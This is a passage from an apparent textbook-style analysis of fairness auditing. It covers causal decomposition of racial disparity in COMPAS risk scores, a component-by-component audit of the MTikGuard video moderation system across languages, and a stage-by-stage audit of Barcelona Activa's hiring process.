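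Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had independently reached a similar result for scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off. They required the score to be calibrated in each group, and its average to be the same in both groups for reoffenders and for non-reoffenders. These requirements conflict when the groups have different base rates. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which means that x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless x = 0 and y = 1, when the score predicts perfectly who will reoffend.

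Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to any way of assigning risk scores, so replacing the software with human judges would not avoid it.

### Paths from race to the score

Both proofs take the base rates as given, regardless of what caused them. But the cause matters when judging or repairing the disparity. If Black defendants score higher because the software penalises race itself, the gap needs a different remedy from one caused by differences in age.

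The size of a gap doesn't show which explanation is right. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates this with two models of university admissions, based on a 1970s case at Berkeley. In the first model, the university ignores gender and admits 80% of applicants to the sciences and 10% of applicants to the arts. 70% of men and 50% of women apply to the sciences, so the university admits 59% of men and 45% of women overall. In the second model, the university discriminates by gender, admitting 24% of men and 10% of women regardless of department. The gap is 14 percentage points in both models. An investigator who also knew each applicant's department could tell them apart, because in the first model men and women have equal chances within each department.

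In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) draw a similar graph for COMPAS. It contains race, age, sex, the score, and three facts about a defendant's criminal history: the number of juvenile offences, the number of prior offences and the degree of the current charge. One arrow goes straight from race to the score. Others go from race to the criminal history and from there to the score, because bias in policing and the courts may have affected people's records.

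A two-headed arrow joins race to age and sex, meaning that they vary together for reasons the graph doesn't show. Age and sex then influence the score, both directly and through criminal history. Researchers call this link between race and the score a spurious path because race doesn't cause the resulting difference in scores. For example, if non-white defendants in the county are younger on average, they will have higher average scores, since ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher-risk score.

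### Dividing up the disparity

The graph makes it possible to split the total gap between white and non-white defendants into three parts. The method compares four rates of high-risk predictions, two real and two hypothetical.

| Rate | Whose rate it is | Race on the direct path | Criminal history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | White defendants | White | As it is |
| B | White defendants | Non-white | As it is |
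| C | White defendants | Non-white | As it would be if they were non-white |
| D | Non-white defendants | Non-white | As it is |

The total disparity is D − A, and it can be written as:

D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

B − A is the direct effect, because only the race on the direct path changes. C − B is the indirect effect, which comes from the change in criminal history. D − C is the spurious effect, which comes from the difference in age and sex between the two populations, because race is non-white on every path in both C and D. Plečko and Bareinboim define the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction and subtract them, so their published figures for these two effects have the opposite sign.

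Nobody can observe B or C, but if the graph is right, an analyst can estimate them from ordinary records. For C, the analyst reweights the non-white defendants to have the same mix of ages and sexes as the white defendants. For B, the reweighting also matches criminal histories. Applying the same calculation to actual reoffending gives a benchmark for the software. The table shows Plečko and Bareinboim's estimates in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

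| Part of the disparity | Northpointe's predictions | Actual reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.1 ± 2.6 |
| Indirect, through criminal history | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 1.2 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 3.2 ± 1.5 |
| Sum | 17.5 | 8.2 |

The racial gap in the predictions is about twice the gap in reoffending, and most of the excess is in the direct effect of race. Once the analysis accounts for age, sex and criminal history, race makes no detectable difference to reoffending but still affects the predictions. Neither ProPublica's error rates nor Northpointe's predictive values could have shown this.

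A direct effect of race on the score doesn't show that the software uses race as an input. In this graph, the direct effect includes every route from race to the score that bypasses the three criminal history variables. The software also uses questionnaire answers, and any that differ by race and aren't in the graph will appear as a direct effect. An investigator with access to the answers could check whether they explain it.

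Comparing white defendants with everyone else is also crude. In ProPublica's regression, Black defendants were more likely than similar white defendants to get a higher-risk score, but Hispanic defendants were less likely to. Combining the two groups probably hides part of the effect on Black defendants.

An average can hide a direct effect completely. In a hiring example from *Causal Fairness Analysis*, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire women than men among younger applicants, and 20 points less likely to hire men than women among older ones. The average direct effect of gender is zero, although the company uses gender in every decision. Plečko and Bareinboim propose estimating effects within narrower groups, which requires more data.

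The spurious part can be split further. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) applies a related measure to reoffending in the same data and attributes about 85% of the spurious effect to age and the rest to sex.

### The individual version

The decomposition describes groups, but a defendant may want to know whether their own score would have been lower if they had been white. Matt Kusner and three co-authors based a definition of fairness on this question in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership causes changed accordingly. For a Black defendant, the comparison is with a white version of the same person, who might have fewer prior arrests. Deleting race from the inputs is therefore not enough to make a score counterfactually fair.

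Plečko and Bareinboim prove that an auditor generally can't tell from records and a causal graph whether a system meets this standard. They give two models of a company's salaries that have the same graph and would produce the same data. In the first, changing a person's gender would leave their salary the same. In the second, it would move someone who is above average on an intermediate variable to equally far below average, which would change their salary. The data can't distinguish the models because the averages are identical and no one sees the same person as both a man and a woman. *Fair Enough?* (2023) makes the same point about individual effects in general. To apply the definition, an auditor has to assume the exact equations that link the variables, which is a much stronger assumption than a causal graph.

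Plečko and Bareinboim also object that the definition combines the direct and indirect effects, which can cancel each other out. A company could pay women less because they are women, make up the difference through some other variable, and still satisfy the definition. Third, they object that the definition does not account for spurious paths. In the COMPAS data, race is associated with age and sex, and none of the recorded variables explains why.

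### Which paths are unfair

How much of the 17.5-point gap is unjust depends on which reasons for it are considered legitimate, and the decomposition doesn't determine that. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that allows predictions to differ between racial groups because of age and sex, but not because of race itself or criminal history. Under that ruling, the direct and indirect effects are both discriminatory and total 13.7 points. If the court also accepted criminal history as a legitimate reason, only the 6-point direct effect would clearly remain. If it accepted none of these reasons, the whole gap would count as discriminatory. Plečko and Bareinboim say their choice of which reasons to allow was arbitrary.

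Plečko and Bareinboim propose a test for each causal path. An effect along a forbidden path must be zero. An effect along a permitted path must be the same size in the predictions as in the real outcome, so that a developer can't use a legitimate reason to justify an exaggerated penalty. The test amounts to demographic parity if every path is forbidden, and leads to predictive parity, the standard Northpointe used in its defence, if every path is permitted. They conclude that the two measures are ends of a single scale, and that a society chooses a point on it by deciding which reasons are acceptable.

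In new predictors built from the COMPAS data, forbidding more causal paths brought the groups' prediction rates closer together but made the predictors less accurate and less well calibrated. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) measures this trade-off for each path. Removing the effect of criminal history reduced accuracy about twice as much as removing the effect of age and sex, and it reduced the disparity by 5%, compared with 3%. Removing the direct effect barely reduced accuracy.

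People can agree on every arrow in a causal model and still disagree about which paths to forbid. Someone who thinks prior arrests mostly reflect what a person has done will see criminal history as a fair basis for prediction, while someone who thinks they mostly reflect where police patrol will see it as indirect discrimination. Even the use of age and sex is open to dispute. ProPublica found that women with high scores reoffended less often than men with high scores (47.5% compared with 61.2%), so a judge who reads the scores the same way for both will be too harsh on women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

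### Rival beliefs and feedback loops

Lam's *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* traces these disagreements to political beliefs about why groups have different outcomes. In Lam's basic graph, group membership influences an underlying quality such as merit or creditworthiness. That quality shapes a person's data, and the data determine the decision. People on the right tend to attribute disparities to individual behaviour, so they regard the data as unbiased and want decisions to ignore group membership. People on the left tend to attribute disparities to social conditions, so they think the data reflect past discrimination and want decisions to correct for it by considering group membership.

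Lam draws each belief as its own graph, marking the arrows that its supporters consider biased. Each side's remedy counts as discrimination on the other side's graph, because ignoring group membership passes on old injustice if the data are biased, and using it is reverse discrimination if they are not. The scheme simplifies politics a great deal, but it explains why more data on decisions rarely ends the argument. It also shows that supporters of affirmative action would sometimes deliberately use the direct path, which Plečko and Bareinboim's imaginary court forbids.

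These graphs can't contain a cycle, because the mathematics only works if no variable causes itself. Yet a high score could lead to detention, then a lost job, then another arrest, which would raise the next score. Lam represents cycles with causal loop diagrams, a tool from system dynamics. An arrow gets a plus sign if the two variables it connects move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, so a change keeps growing, and one with an odd number is balancing, so a change tends to die away. The detention loop is reinforcing because all its arrows are positive.

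Lam combines three standard patterns. In the first, a group that starts with more resources does better, and its success justifies giving it still more. In the second, some constraint eventually limits the leading group's success, so the other group can catch up. In the third, a quick outside remedy reduces a problem but draws effort away from a slower, more lasting solution. Lam treats affirmative action as such a remedy and concludes that it narrows disparities in the short term but may widen them in the long term. Lam finds that ignoring group membership does the reverse.

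This conclusion depends on signs that Lam chose rather than estimated from data. For example, Lam assumes that students admitted through affirmative action may struggle and lose the motivation to improve. If attending a better university instead improves their skills, that part of the loop changes sign and the policy narrows the gap over time. Lam also cites the contrast between the economic success of Asian Americans and the position of Black Americans as evidence, but acknowledges that immigration may have selected Asian Americans for education and careers. The diagrams are useful for stating a theory about feedback, but someone then has to measure the links. An acyclic graph can also represent feedback if it has a separate copy of each variable for every year, though it soon becomes large.

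### Objections to the causal approach

The estimates depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Plečko and Bareinboim assume that no hidden factor influences both criminal history and reoffending, but growing up in a poor neighbourhood could easily affect both. If it does, the analysis will attribute some of the effect to the wrong path. They suggest partial identification, which means calculating the range of values consistent with the data under weaker assumptions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies this method to the effect of race on a recidivism score and divides that effect into the same three parts.

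Ferrara's 2026 thesis presents two tests that don't need a complete causal graph. The first takes a ranking and people's group membership, removes from each whatever the observed features can explain, and checks whether what remains is still related. The second measures how much each feature contributed to each decision, and tests whether a classifier can predict people's group from those contributions. This second test can detect a model that favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another, even if the groups' totals are equal. Neither test can determine whether a feature such as prior arrests is a fair reason for a decision.

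A more basic objection is that race may not be the kind of thing that can be a cause. A doctor can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but no one can change a defendant's race and leave the rest of the person's life unchanged. It is unclear whether the change would include skin colour, name, parents, or the neighbourhood where the person grew up. If being Black in America partly means attracting more attention from the police, then race and arrest history are not separate variables that a causal model can connect with an arrow.

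Plečko and Bareinboim accept that nobody can intervene on race, but reply that the comparison still has a precise meaning within a stated model and helps separate different sources of disparity. That answers the mathematical worry but leaves open whether the model describes anything real. Causal claims about perceived race are easier to justify because researchers can change it. Lam cites a well-known experiment in which employers treated identical résumés differently depending on whether the name sounded Black or white. Experiments like this can measure the direct effect of race on a human decision, but they reveal little about how race shaped someone's criminal record over twenty years.

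The COMPAS data are also flawed. ProPublica's court records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could not follow people scored after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. It dropped those who had not reoffended but kept those who had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds that this raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error makes the positive predictive values too high but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so it weakens the figures Northpointe relied on more than ProPublica's main finding. Plečko and Bareinboim used data from the same source, so their estimates for actual reoffending may be affected too. They also describe the defendants as people on parole, although ProPublica kept only people awaiting trial.

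## A content-moderation system tested component by component

A causal graph of COMPAS depends on assumptions about how race, age and criminal history affect one another. The connections inside a software pipeline are easier to check, because an investigator can record what passes from one component to the next, or remove a component and run the rest. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, an audit that Kardelen Subasi and Jarosław Chudziak published in November 2026, relies mainly on such records. It compares how MTikGuard, a system that other academics built to keep harmful TikTok videos away from children, treats clips in Vietnamese and English.

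### How the system judges a video

MTikGuard receives a raw video file, without the caption or the uploader's name. It samples frames, transcribes the speech, and extracts any on-screen text. It then joins the transcript and the on-screen text and keeps only the first 64 word pieces, which are the words and fragments of words that a language model takes as input. The auditors found this limit in the code, but the published description of MTikGuard does not mention it.

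One encoder turns the frames into a list of numbers, called features, and another does the same for the text. A final layer combines the two lists and assigns one of four labels: Safe, Adult Content, Harmful Content or Suicide. The audit treats any clip not labeled Safe as flagged.

The test data consist of 790 clips. A language-detection program classed 482 as Vietnamese and 234 as English, and could not confidently identify the language of the other 74. The auditors kept those 74 as a third group because discarding them could have hidden a disparity. The data do not include the creators' ethnicity or nationality, so the audit compares languages only.

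The audit needs the text and features recorded before fusion, as well as the logged decisions and correctness labels. MTikGuard's processed training data had not been released, so the auditors rebuilt the system from the public videos and code, using a smaller speech recognition model. Their results therefore describe a close copy of MTikGuard.

### One standard for three stages

The audit looks for disparities in the text left after the cut-off, in the features, and in the final decisions. Each stage uses a different unit, so an auditor cannot tell whether a 10-point gap in the remaining text is larger or smaller than a 5-point gap in error rates. An auditor who went by size alone might report the most striking number, which often comes from the smallest group.

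The auditors therefore applied the same significance standard at every stage. They counted a disparity only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. When they made several comparisons together, they used the Holm correction, which tightens the threshold because a chance disparity becomes more likely with more comparisons. For the final decisions, they also required a gap of at least 5 percentage points.

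The tests share a standard but are not equally sensitive. A test of the text cut-off can use every clip, because the cut-off applies to all of them, while a test for wrongful flags can use only the 200 safe clips in the data.

| | Vietnamese | English | Unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 482 | 234 | 74 |
| Safe clips | 142 | 46 | 12 |
| Safe clips wrongly flagged | 14 (9.9%) | 4 (8.7%) | 2 (16.7%) |
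| Harmful clips wrongly passed | 16 of 340 (4.7%) | 4 of 188 (2.1%) | 0 of 62 |

The system made the right decision on 95% of clips. The largest gap in false positive rates, between unidentified and English clips, is 8 points, but it depends on very few cases. If the system had passed one more of the 12 safe unidentified clips, that group's rate would have been 8.3%, slightly below the English rate. Chance alone would produce a gap this large more than half the time (p = 0.59), and none of the other comparisons between groups was significant either.

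This is poor evidence that the decisions are fair. If the 8-point gap were real, a test on so few clips would have about an 11% chance of detecting it. The test would have had an 80% chance of finding a difference between Vietnamese and English clips only if the system wrongly flagged 27 to 30% of the safe Vietnamese ones, about three times the English rate.

### Where the disparity first appears

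The first significant disparity appears at the text cut-off, where the median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text, compared with 76.2% for the median English clip (p = 0.042 after correction). The proportion of clips that lost any text did not differ significantly (66.8% of Vietnamese clips and 62.0% of English clips).

The auditors attribute the disparity to how the software splits words, because Vietnamese text needs 6.9% more word pieces per character. By a rough calculation, that explains only part of the disparity. An English clip that keeps 76.2% of its text must be about 84 word pieces long. A clip 6.9% longer would have about 90 and still keep 71% of its text. The rest of the disparity is probably because the Vietnamese clips contain more text. The auditors found no significant difference in the amount of text (p = 0.18), but that does not establish that the amounts were equal.

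The auditors trained a simple classifier to guess a clip's language group from its features. Using the text features, it scored 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.30 when the auditors shuffled the language labels. Using the video features, it scored 0.34, compared with 0.33 for shuffled labels. The text result is highly significant but unsurprising, because the text is in Vietnamese or English. It does not establish that the final layer treats the languages differently.

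The auditors also reran the classifier with one kind of input removed at a time, which an outsider with only the logs could not do. Without the video, it flagged every clip. The gaps between groups disappeared only because the classifier no longer distinguished safe clips from harmful ones. When the auditors removed either the transcript or the on-screen text, no group's error rate changed by more than about two points. This suggests that the decisions depend mostly on the video, so losing some text at the cut-off may do little harm.

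Subasi and Chudziak did not retrain the system with a higher limit, so they could not tell whether the lost text changes any decisions. The disparity may fade before the final layer, or it may persist in the decisions but go undetected because there are too few of them.

### Removing a step and running the pipeline again

Someone with the code and training data can test this kind of question directly. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, trained pipelines with and without one preprocessing step, which prepares the data for the model, and compared the two versions' predictions for the same people. For each group, they counted the people whom the step moved from an unfavourable prediction to a favourable one, subtracted those it moved the other way, and divided by the size of the group. The effect of the step is the disadvantaged group's result minus the advantaged group's, so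 a negative number means that the step favours the advantaged group.

Dropping incomplete records is a common preprocessing step. Suppose a bank has records of 100 self-employed borrowers, 50 from each of two groups, and lends to self-employed people only if at least two-thirds of those past borrowers repaid. In group A, 25 repaid, and in group B, 45 did, so the overall rate is 70% and the bank lends. But 10 of group A's records and 40 of group B's have no income figure. If the bank drops these records, and the gaps are unrelated to repayment, it keeps 40 records from group A, with 20 repayments, and 10 from group B, with 9. The overall rate falls to 29 out of 50, or 58%, and the bank stops lending to the self-employed.

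Now 100 people from each group apply. Group A includes 60 employees and 20 self-employed people, and group B includes 40 of each. The bank approves all the employees and refuses the remaining 20 people in each group, whether or not it keeps the incomplete records. If it keeps them, it approves 80 from each group. If it drops them, it approves 60 from group A and 40 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.67. The effect of dropping them is −0.40 − (−0.20) = −0.20. Group B loses more, even though its self-employed borrowers had the better repayment record. The bank could have avoided this by filling in the missing incomes with an average.

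Biswas and Rajan examined 69 steps in 37 pipelines, most of them from the data science website Kaggle. The pipelines used five datasets, covering German credit applicants, American census respondents, bank marketing, Titanic passengers and COMPAS defendants. The researchers also tried common steps in simpler pipelines, and found the following patterns.

| Kind of step | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|
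| Dropping rows with missing values | Increased unfairness; filling in the values was fairer |
| Creating new variables by hand | Often increased unfairness, with some exceptions |
| Replacing categories with numbers (1, 2, 3...) | Increased unfairness in the German credit and Titanic data; a separate column for each category did not |
| Adding or removing cases to balance the outcomes | Largest effects; increased unfairness in three of four datasets |
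| Keeping only the most predictive variables | Often increased unfairness |
| Rescaling variables | Usually little effect |

Some of these results are more worrying than others. One Titanic pipeline extracted titles such as Mr and Mrs from passengers' names, which made its survival predictions differ much more by sex. This matters much less than the same change would in a lending model, because women on the Titanic did survive more often than men and nobody gains or loses anything from the prediction.

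A step can also exclude people unequally with almost no effect on the predictions. The COMPAS pipeline, which follows ProPublica's analysis, drops defendants who were screened more than 30 days before or after their arrest. This removes proportionally more men than women, but Biswas and Rajan measured an effect of less than 0.005 on every fairness measure. Their benchmark compares racial groups in this dataset, so the result does not show whether the filter affects men and women differently. Still, the small effect suggests that the text cut-off in MTikGuard could also be harmless.

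### Which component to repair

The component where a disparity appears is not always the best one to change. A study from October 2026 corrected a disparity that had several sources by changing only one component. It concerned retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using documents the system looks up. A retriever finds possible documents, a reranker puts them in order, and a generator writes the answer from the top few.

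In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked such a system questions to which a man and a woman were both correct answers, so the right reply was "Both". They measured disparity as the percentage of replies naming only the man minus the percentage naming only the woman. The system favoured men by 2.1 percentage points on questions about actors and filmmakers, and women by 3.6 points on human rights. Across nine topics, the average disparity was only 0.6 points in favour of women because opposite disparities partly cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the average was 1.7 points.

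Both retrieval and generation contributed to the disparity. On eight of the nine topics, the woman's article was more likely than the man's to be among the top five documents, but the system still favoured the man on four topics. Balancing the documents by gender made the disparity slightly worse on this dataset but reduced it on a second one.

Park and colleagues changed only the reranker. They gave the generator one document at a time and recorded which person it named. For each topic, they then trained a version of the reranker to rank documents higher if they led the generator to name someone of the gender it had named less often. This cut the average disparity by 51% on the first dataset and by 40% on the second, without reducing accuracy. A single reranker trained for all the topics did not reduce the disparity on the first dataset, because it shifted most topics in the same direction.

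They chose the reranker because retraining the generator is expensive and changing the retriever could exclude useful documents that no later component can recover. A reranker only reorders what the retriever has found. Dwork and Ilvento's result that fair components can form an unfair system is another reason not to correct every component separately. The drawback is that the new reranker compensates for the tendencies of a particular generator, so an engineer who replaces the generator has to check the whole system again. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two other generators, the reductions were 31% and 33%.

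### Errors passed down speech pipelines

The reranker could compensate because the documents it needed were still available, but speech pipelines often lose information at the start. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) used speech recognition software to transcribe spoken questions for systems that retrieve documents and write answers. The test used one synthetic voice for each of four English accents. On the first set of questions, the software got 9.4% of words wrong for the American voice and 14.5% for the Nigerian one. The table gives the answer scores for that set, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answer.

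| | Simple retrieval | Complex retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original written question | 0.617 | 0.730 |
| American voice | 0.574 | 0.688 |
| Nigerian voice | 0.513 | 0.588 |
| Loss from written question to Nigerian voice | 0.104 (17%) | 0.142 (19%) |
| Gap between American and Nigerian voices | 0.061 | 0.100 |

The complex system links documents through the names they share and searches again as it reasons. It gave better answers for both voices, but the gap between the voices was wider. Across three sets of questions, the drop in score between the written question and the Nigerian voice was 36 to 67% larger with complex retrieval. Bao concludes that complexity amplifies recognition errors. However, the complex system started from a higher score, and as a proportion of that score its drops were only slightly larger, at 19% against 17% on the first set, 30% against 29% on the second, and 19%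 against 15% on the third.

Most of the failures involved names. In one case the software turned the film title "Hanuman Patal Vijay" into "Honourable Peter Vijay", and the complex system searched for the wrong name. Replacing each garbled name with the most similar-sounding one in the documents recovered at most 11% of the loss. Bao does not present the work as a fairness audit, and one synthetic voice cannot represent a country's speakers. But the software made more errors on 500 real recordings of Nigerian speech, so the synthetic voice probably does not exaggerate the problem.

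Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, found that speech recognition errors reduced the performance of stronger and weaker language models by similar proportions. This suggests that most of the damage happens during transcription and that a better language model will not undo it. In noisy conditions, a model that processed audio directly outperformed a comparable system that transcribed it first. But speech recognition can help some speakers by turning dialect into standard language. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) reports that systems using the best recognition software classified German dialect speech more accurately than the same language models classified dialect text.

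Later components never receive the text that MTikGuard cuts off, so if the missing text turns out to affect decisions, the fix has to be made at or before the cut-off. Raising the limit would be simple, and would help whether text exceeds it because of how words are split or because the clips are long.

### Interacting steps and biased labels

Testing steps one at a time can miss a problem when two steps do the same thing. Suppose a bank's form rejects people without a payslip, and its scoring model would reject them too. Removing only one check changes nothing because the other still rejects the same people, so an investigator who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters.

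Biswas and Rajan found interactions in real pipelines as well. The same rescaling step favoured opposite groups in two German credit pipelines with different classifiers. In another German credit pipeline, women and men received good ratings at nearly the same rate, but men were 11.7 points ahead when the researchers removed two steps that condensed the input variables. One of those steps had moved 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women from a good rating to a bad one, which favoured women by 2.5 points. The other step did not explain the change by itself, and the separate effects do not add up to the combined one. A developer trying to make the pipeline more neutral by removing the step that favoured women could have made it less fair overall.

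The correctness labels can also be biased. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that annotators are less accurate when they judge speakers with unfamiliar accents or from other cultures. Annotators from different cultures also disagree about which content is hateful. Suppose the people who labelled the TikTok clips had marked 20 harmless Vietnamese clips as harmful, and MTikGuard, trained on similar labels, had flagged all 20. The audit would count those decisions as correct, but the actual false positive rate for Vietnamese clips would be 34 out of 162, or 21%, instead of the 9.9% in the table.

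Biswas and Rajan's simplest measure counts the predictions that change between two versions of a pipeline, so it doesn't require knowing which predictions are correct. But both versions are trained on the same labels. If those labels are biased against one group, both versions can reproduce the bias, and comparing them will not reveal it.

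## A public employment agency in Barcelona audited stage by stage

MTikGuard is all software, so its auditors could record what passed between components and rerun the components. Hiring usually also depends on people, who keep fewer records of what they did. In *Applied and Filtered*, an audit published in August 2026, Gemma Galdón-Clavell examined a process that combines people and software at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. The agency matches registered jobseekers with employers' vacancies, and its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.

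Galdón-Clavell mapped the process in seven stages and analysed about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so someone considered for ten jobs appears ten times. The work was part of an EU-funded research project whose funding terms limited it to bias and fairness. Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, sells audits, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that employers need more of them.

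### Seven stages and their missing records

One analyst at the agency handles each vacancy from its arrival to the shortlist.

| Stage | Who decides | How bias could enter | What record is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A vacancy arrives | Employer | Excessive experience requirements, gendered job titles, low pay for part-time work | Any review of the vacancy before it enters the system |
| 2. An analyst takes it on | Agency | One person makes all the agency's later judgements, without written criteria | Any comparison of different analysts' decisions |
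| 3. The analyst chooses search terms | Analyst | Words that seem neutral can favour one group | The terms used |
| 4. The analyst searches TalentClue | Analyst and platform | Analysts can filter by sex and age; the vendor keeps its ranking method secret | The filters used, and how the platform ranks people |
| 5. The platform returns profiles | Platform | Some groups may appear less often | Which candidates the search left out |
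| 6. The analyst picks a shortlist | Analyst | No fixed criteria | Reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Employer | The agency sets no rules for this stage | Systematic data on who got the job |

The filters for sex and age are the most worrying entry in the table. An analyst could use them to exclude every woman, or everyone over 50, without leaving a trace. There is no evidence that anyone did, but the agency could not rule it out.

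The vendor's secrecy also makes it hard to judge the search terms. Spanish job titles often have masculine and feminine forms, such as *camarero* and *camarera* for waiter and waitress. If an analyst types the masculine form and the platform looks for exact matches, it will miss women who used the feminine form in their profiles. A search by meaning would probably find them. Barcelona Activa doesn't know which method TalentClue uses, how it weighs the parts of a profile, or what any bias tests by the vendor found. The vendor didn't give Galdón-Clavell this information either.

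### Measuring the gaps

Galdón-Clavell first compared the candidates with Barcelona's active labour force, using official survey data for 2019 to 2021. This comparison can reveal groups that never reach the agency, which selection rates can't. Women made up 51.5% of candidates and 47.6% of the labour force, so the agency was reaching them.

The audit then calculated impact ratios, mostly for the chance of reaching a shortlist, and tested each difference for statistical significance at the 5% level. With more than 240,000 records for each sex, even a trivial difference can be significant, so the size of the ratio matters too. Galdón-Clavell used 0.8 only as a benchmark, since neither EU nor Spanish law sets a numerical threshold.

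Galdón-Clavell then stratified the data by calculating the ratio separately within each salary band, sector and type of contract, to compare women with men who were being considered for similar jobs. Galdón-Clavell also did similar calculations for combinations of sex and age to look for gaps that affect only some women. Yearly figures showed whether the gap between the sexes was changing.

The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the results because they treat every record as independent. If analysts shortlist one well-qualified man for 20 jobs, he counts as 20 successes for men.

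### An even total and uneven shortlists

Women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, so a woman's chance of being hired was 0.93 times a man's. This ratio was well above the benchmark and the difference was not statistically significant, but the shortlists were less even.

| Kind of vacancy or candidate | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
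| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

The middle salary band narrowly misses the benchmark. It would have passed if analysts had shortlisted another 13 women out of every 10,000. The highest band passes, although women were at nearly the same disadvantage there. The clearest pattern is that women did as well as men when competing for low-paid and part-time jobs, and worse for the rest. Many of the low-paid jobs are probably also part-time, so the salary and contract figures may partly measure the same thing.

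Men had the advantage in every age group. The ratio was 0.94 for people aged 16 to 25, 0.87 for those aged 26 to 35, 0.93 for those aged 36 to 45 and 0.77 for the oldest group. The gap did not widen steadily with age, although Galdón-Clavell describes it as widening and as a compounded disadvantage for older women. Candidates aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group. Women of that age did much worse than men of the same age, but this does not show that they were also penalised for being older.

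The gap was even larger in the real estate and architecture sector, where women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Analysts therefore shortlisted women at less than half the rate of men. Women's share also fell significantly in industry, energy and logistics, and rose in healthcare, where they were already the majority. It did not change significantly in the other fifteen sectors.

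The vacancies matched to women also had a lower average minimum salary, at €16,492, which was €1,147 less than for men. The average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors, and the gap was significant in 12 of those. Women's concentration in low-paid sectors therefore can't fully explain the gap, though differences in working hours or occupation within sectors still could.

The total may look even because employers favoured women after the shortlist, making up for the earlier gap, as in the example of the company whose interviews offset the gap in its invitations. It may also look even because the hiring data are too limited to show a difference. Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically learn what happens after it sends a shortlist, and Galdón-Clavell doesn't give the number of hires. A fall from 51.5% to 49.8% would be statistically significant only with at least about 3,300 hires. The agency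 forwarded about 0.5% of Spanish candidates' records to employers. At that rate, all 497,000 records would yield about 2,600 forwarded candidates, and not all of them would be hired.

Galdón-Clavell argues that this system would have passed an audit limited to a model's output, like those New York City requires for hiring software. But the reassuring comparison covers the whole process from registration to hiring, including the analysts and employers as well as the software. A test of TalentClue's search results alone might have come out quite differently.

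The evidence for smaller groups is weaker. Analysts shortlisted 10 of the 285 non-binary candidates, or 3.51%. At the men's rate of 11.89%, they would have shortlisted 34. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. The agency also forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but this is weak evidence of a disparity because, at the rate for Spanish candidates, only one or two would have been expected, with a 23% chance of none.

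Spanish candidates were also more likely to reach a shortlist (10.27%) than those from other EU countries (5.80%) or from outside the EU (6.48%). The data don't include language skills or whether Spain recognises a candidate's qualifications. Galdón-Clavell reports 242 non-EU candidates and a forwarding rate of 0.077% for them, but one person out of 242 would be 0.4%, so one of these figures needs checking.

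### Why a narrower gap may not be an improvement

In 2017, the shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. By 2022, the gap was less than 1.3 points. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%, possibly because more people were competing for each vacancy.

When selection rates halve, the gap between them halves too, even if women's relative chances stay the same. The halving alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points. The rest of the fall is a real change in women's relative chances. If there were about as many women as men, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87.

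This could mean that analysts or the platform treated women more fairly. It could also mean that a larger share of the vacancies were for part-time or low-paid jobs, where women already did as well as men. Galdón-Clavell concludes that the aggregated data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The first year, 2017, is also a poor baseline because its data cover only September to December.

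### Platform or analyst

The most certain findings come from the stage map and don't require statistics. The agency keeps no record of search terms, filters or reasons for rejection, it can't inspect the platform's ranking, and it rarely learns who got the job. Women and men had different outcomes at shortlisting, but the figures are not enough to identify who or what caused the difference.

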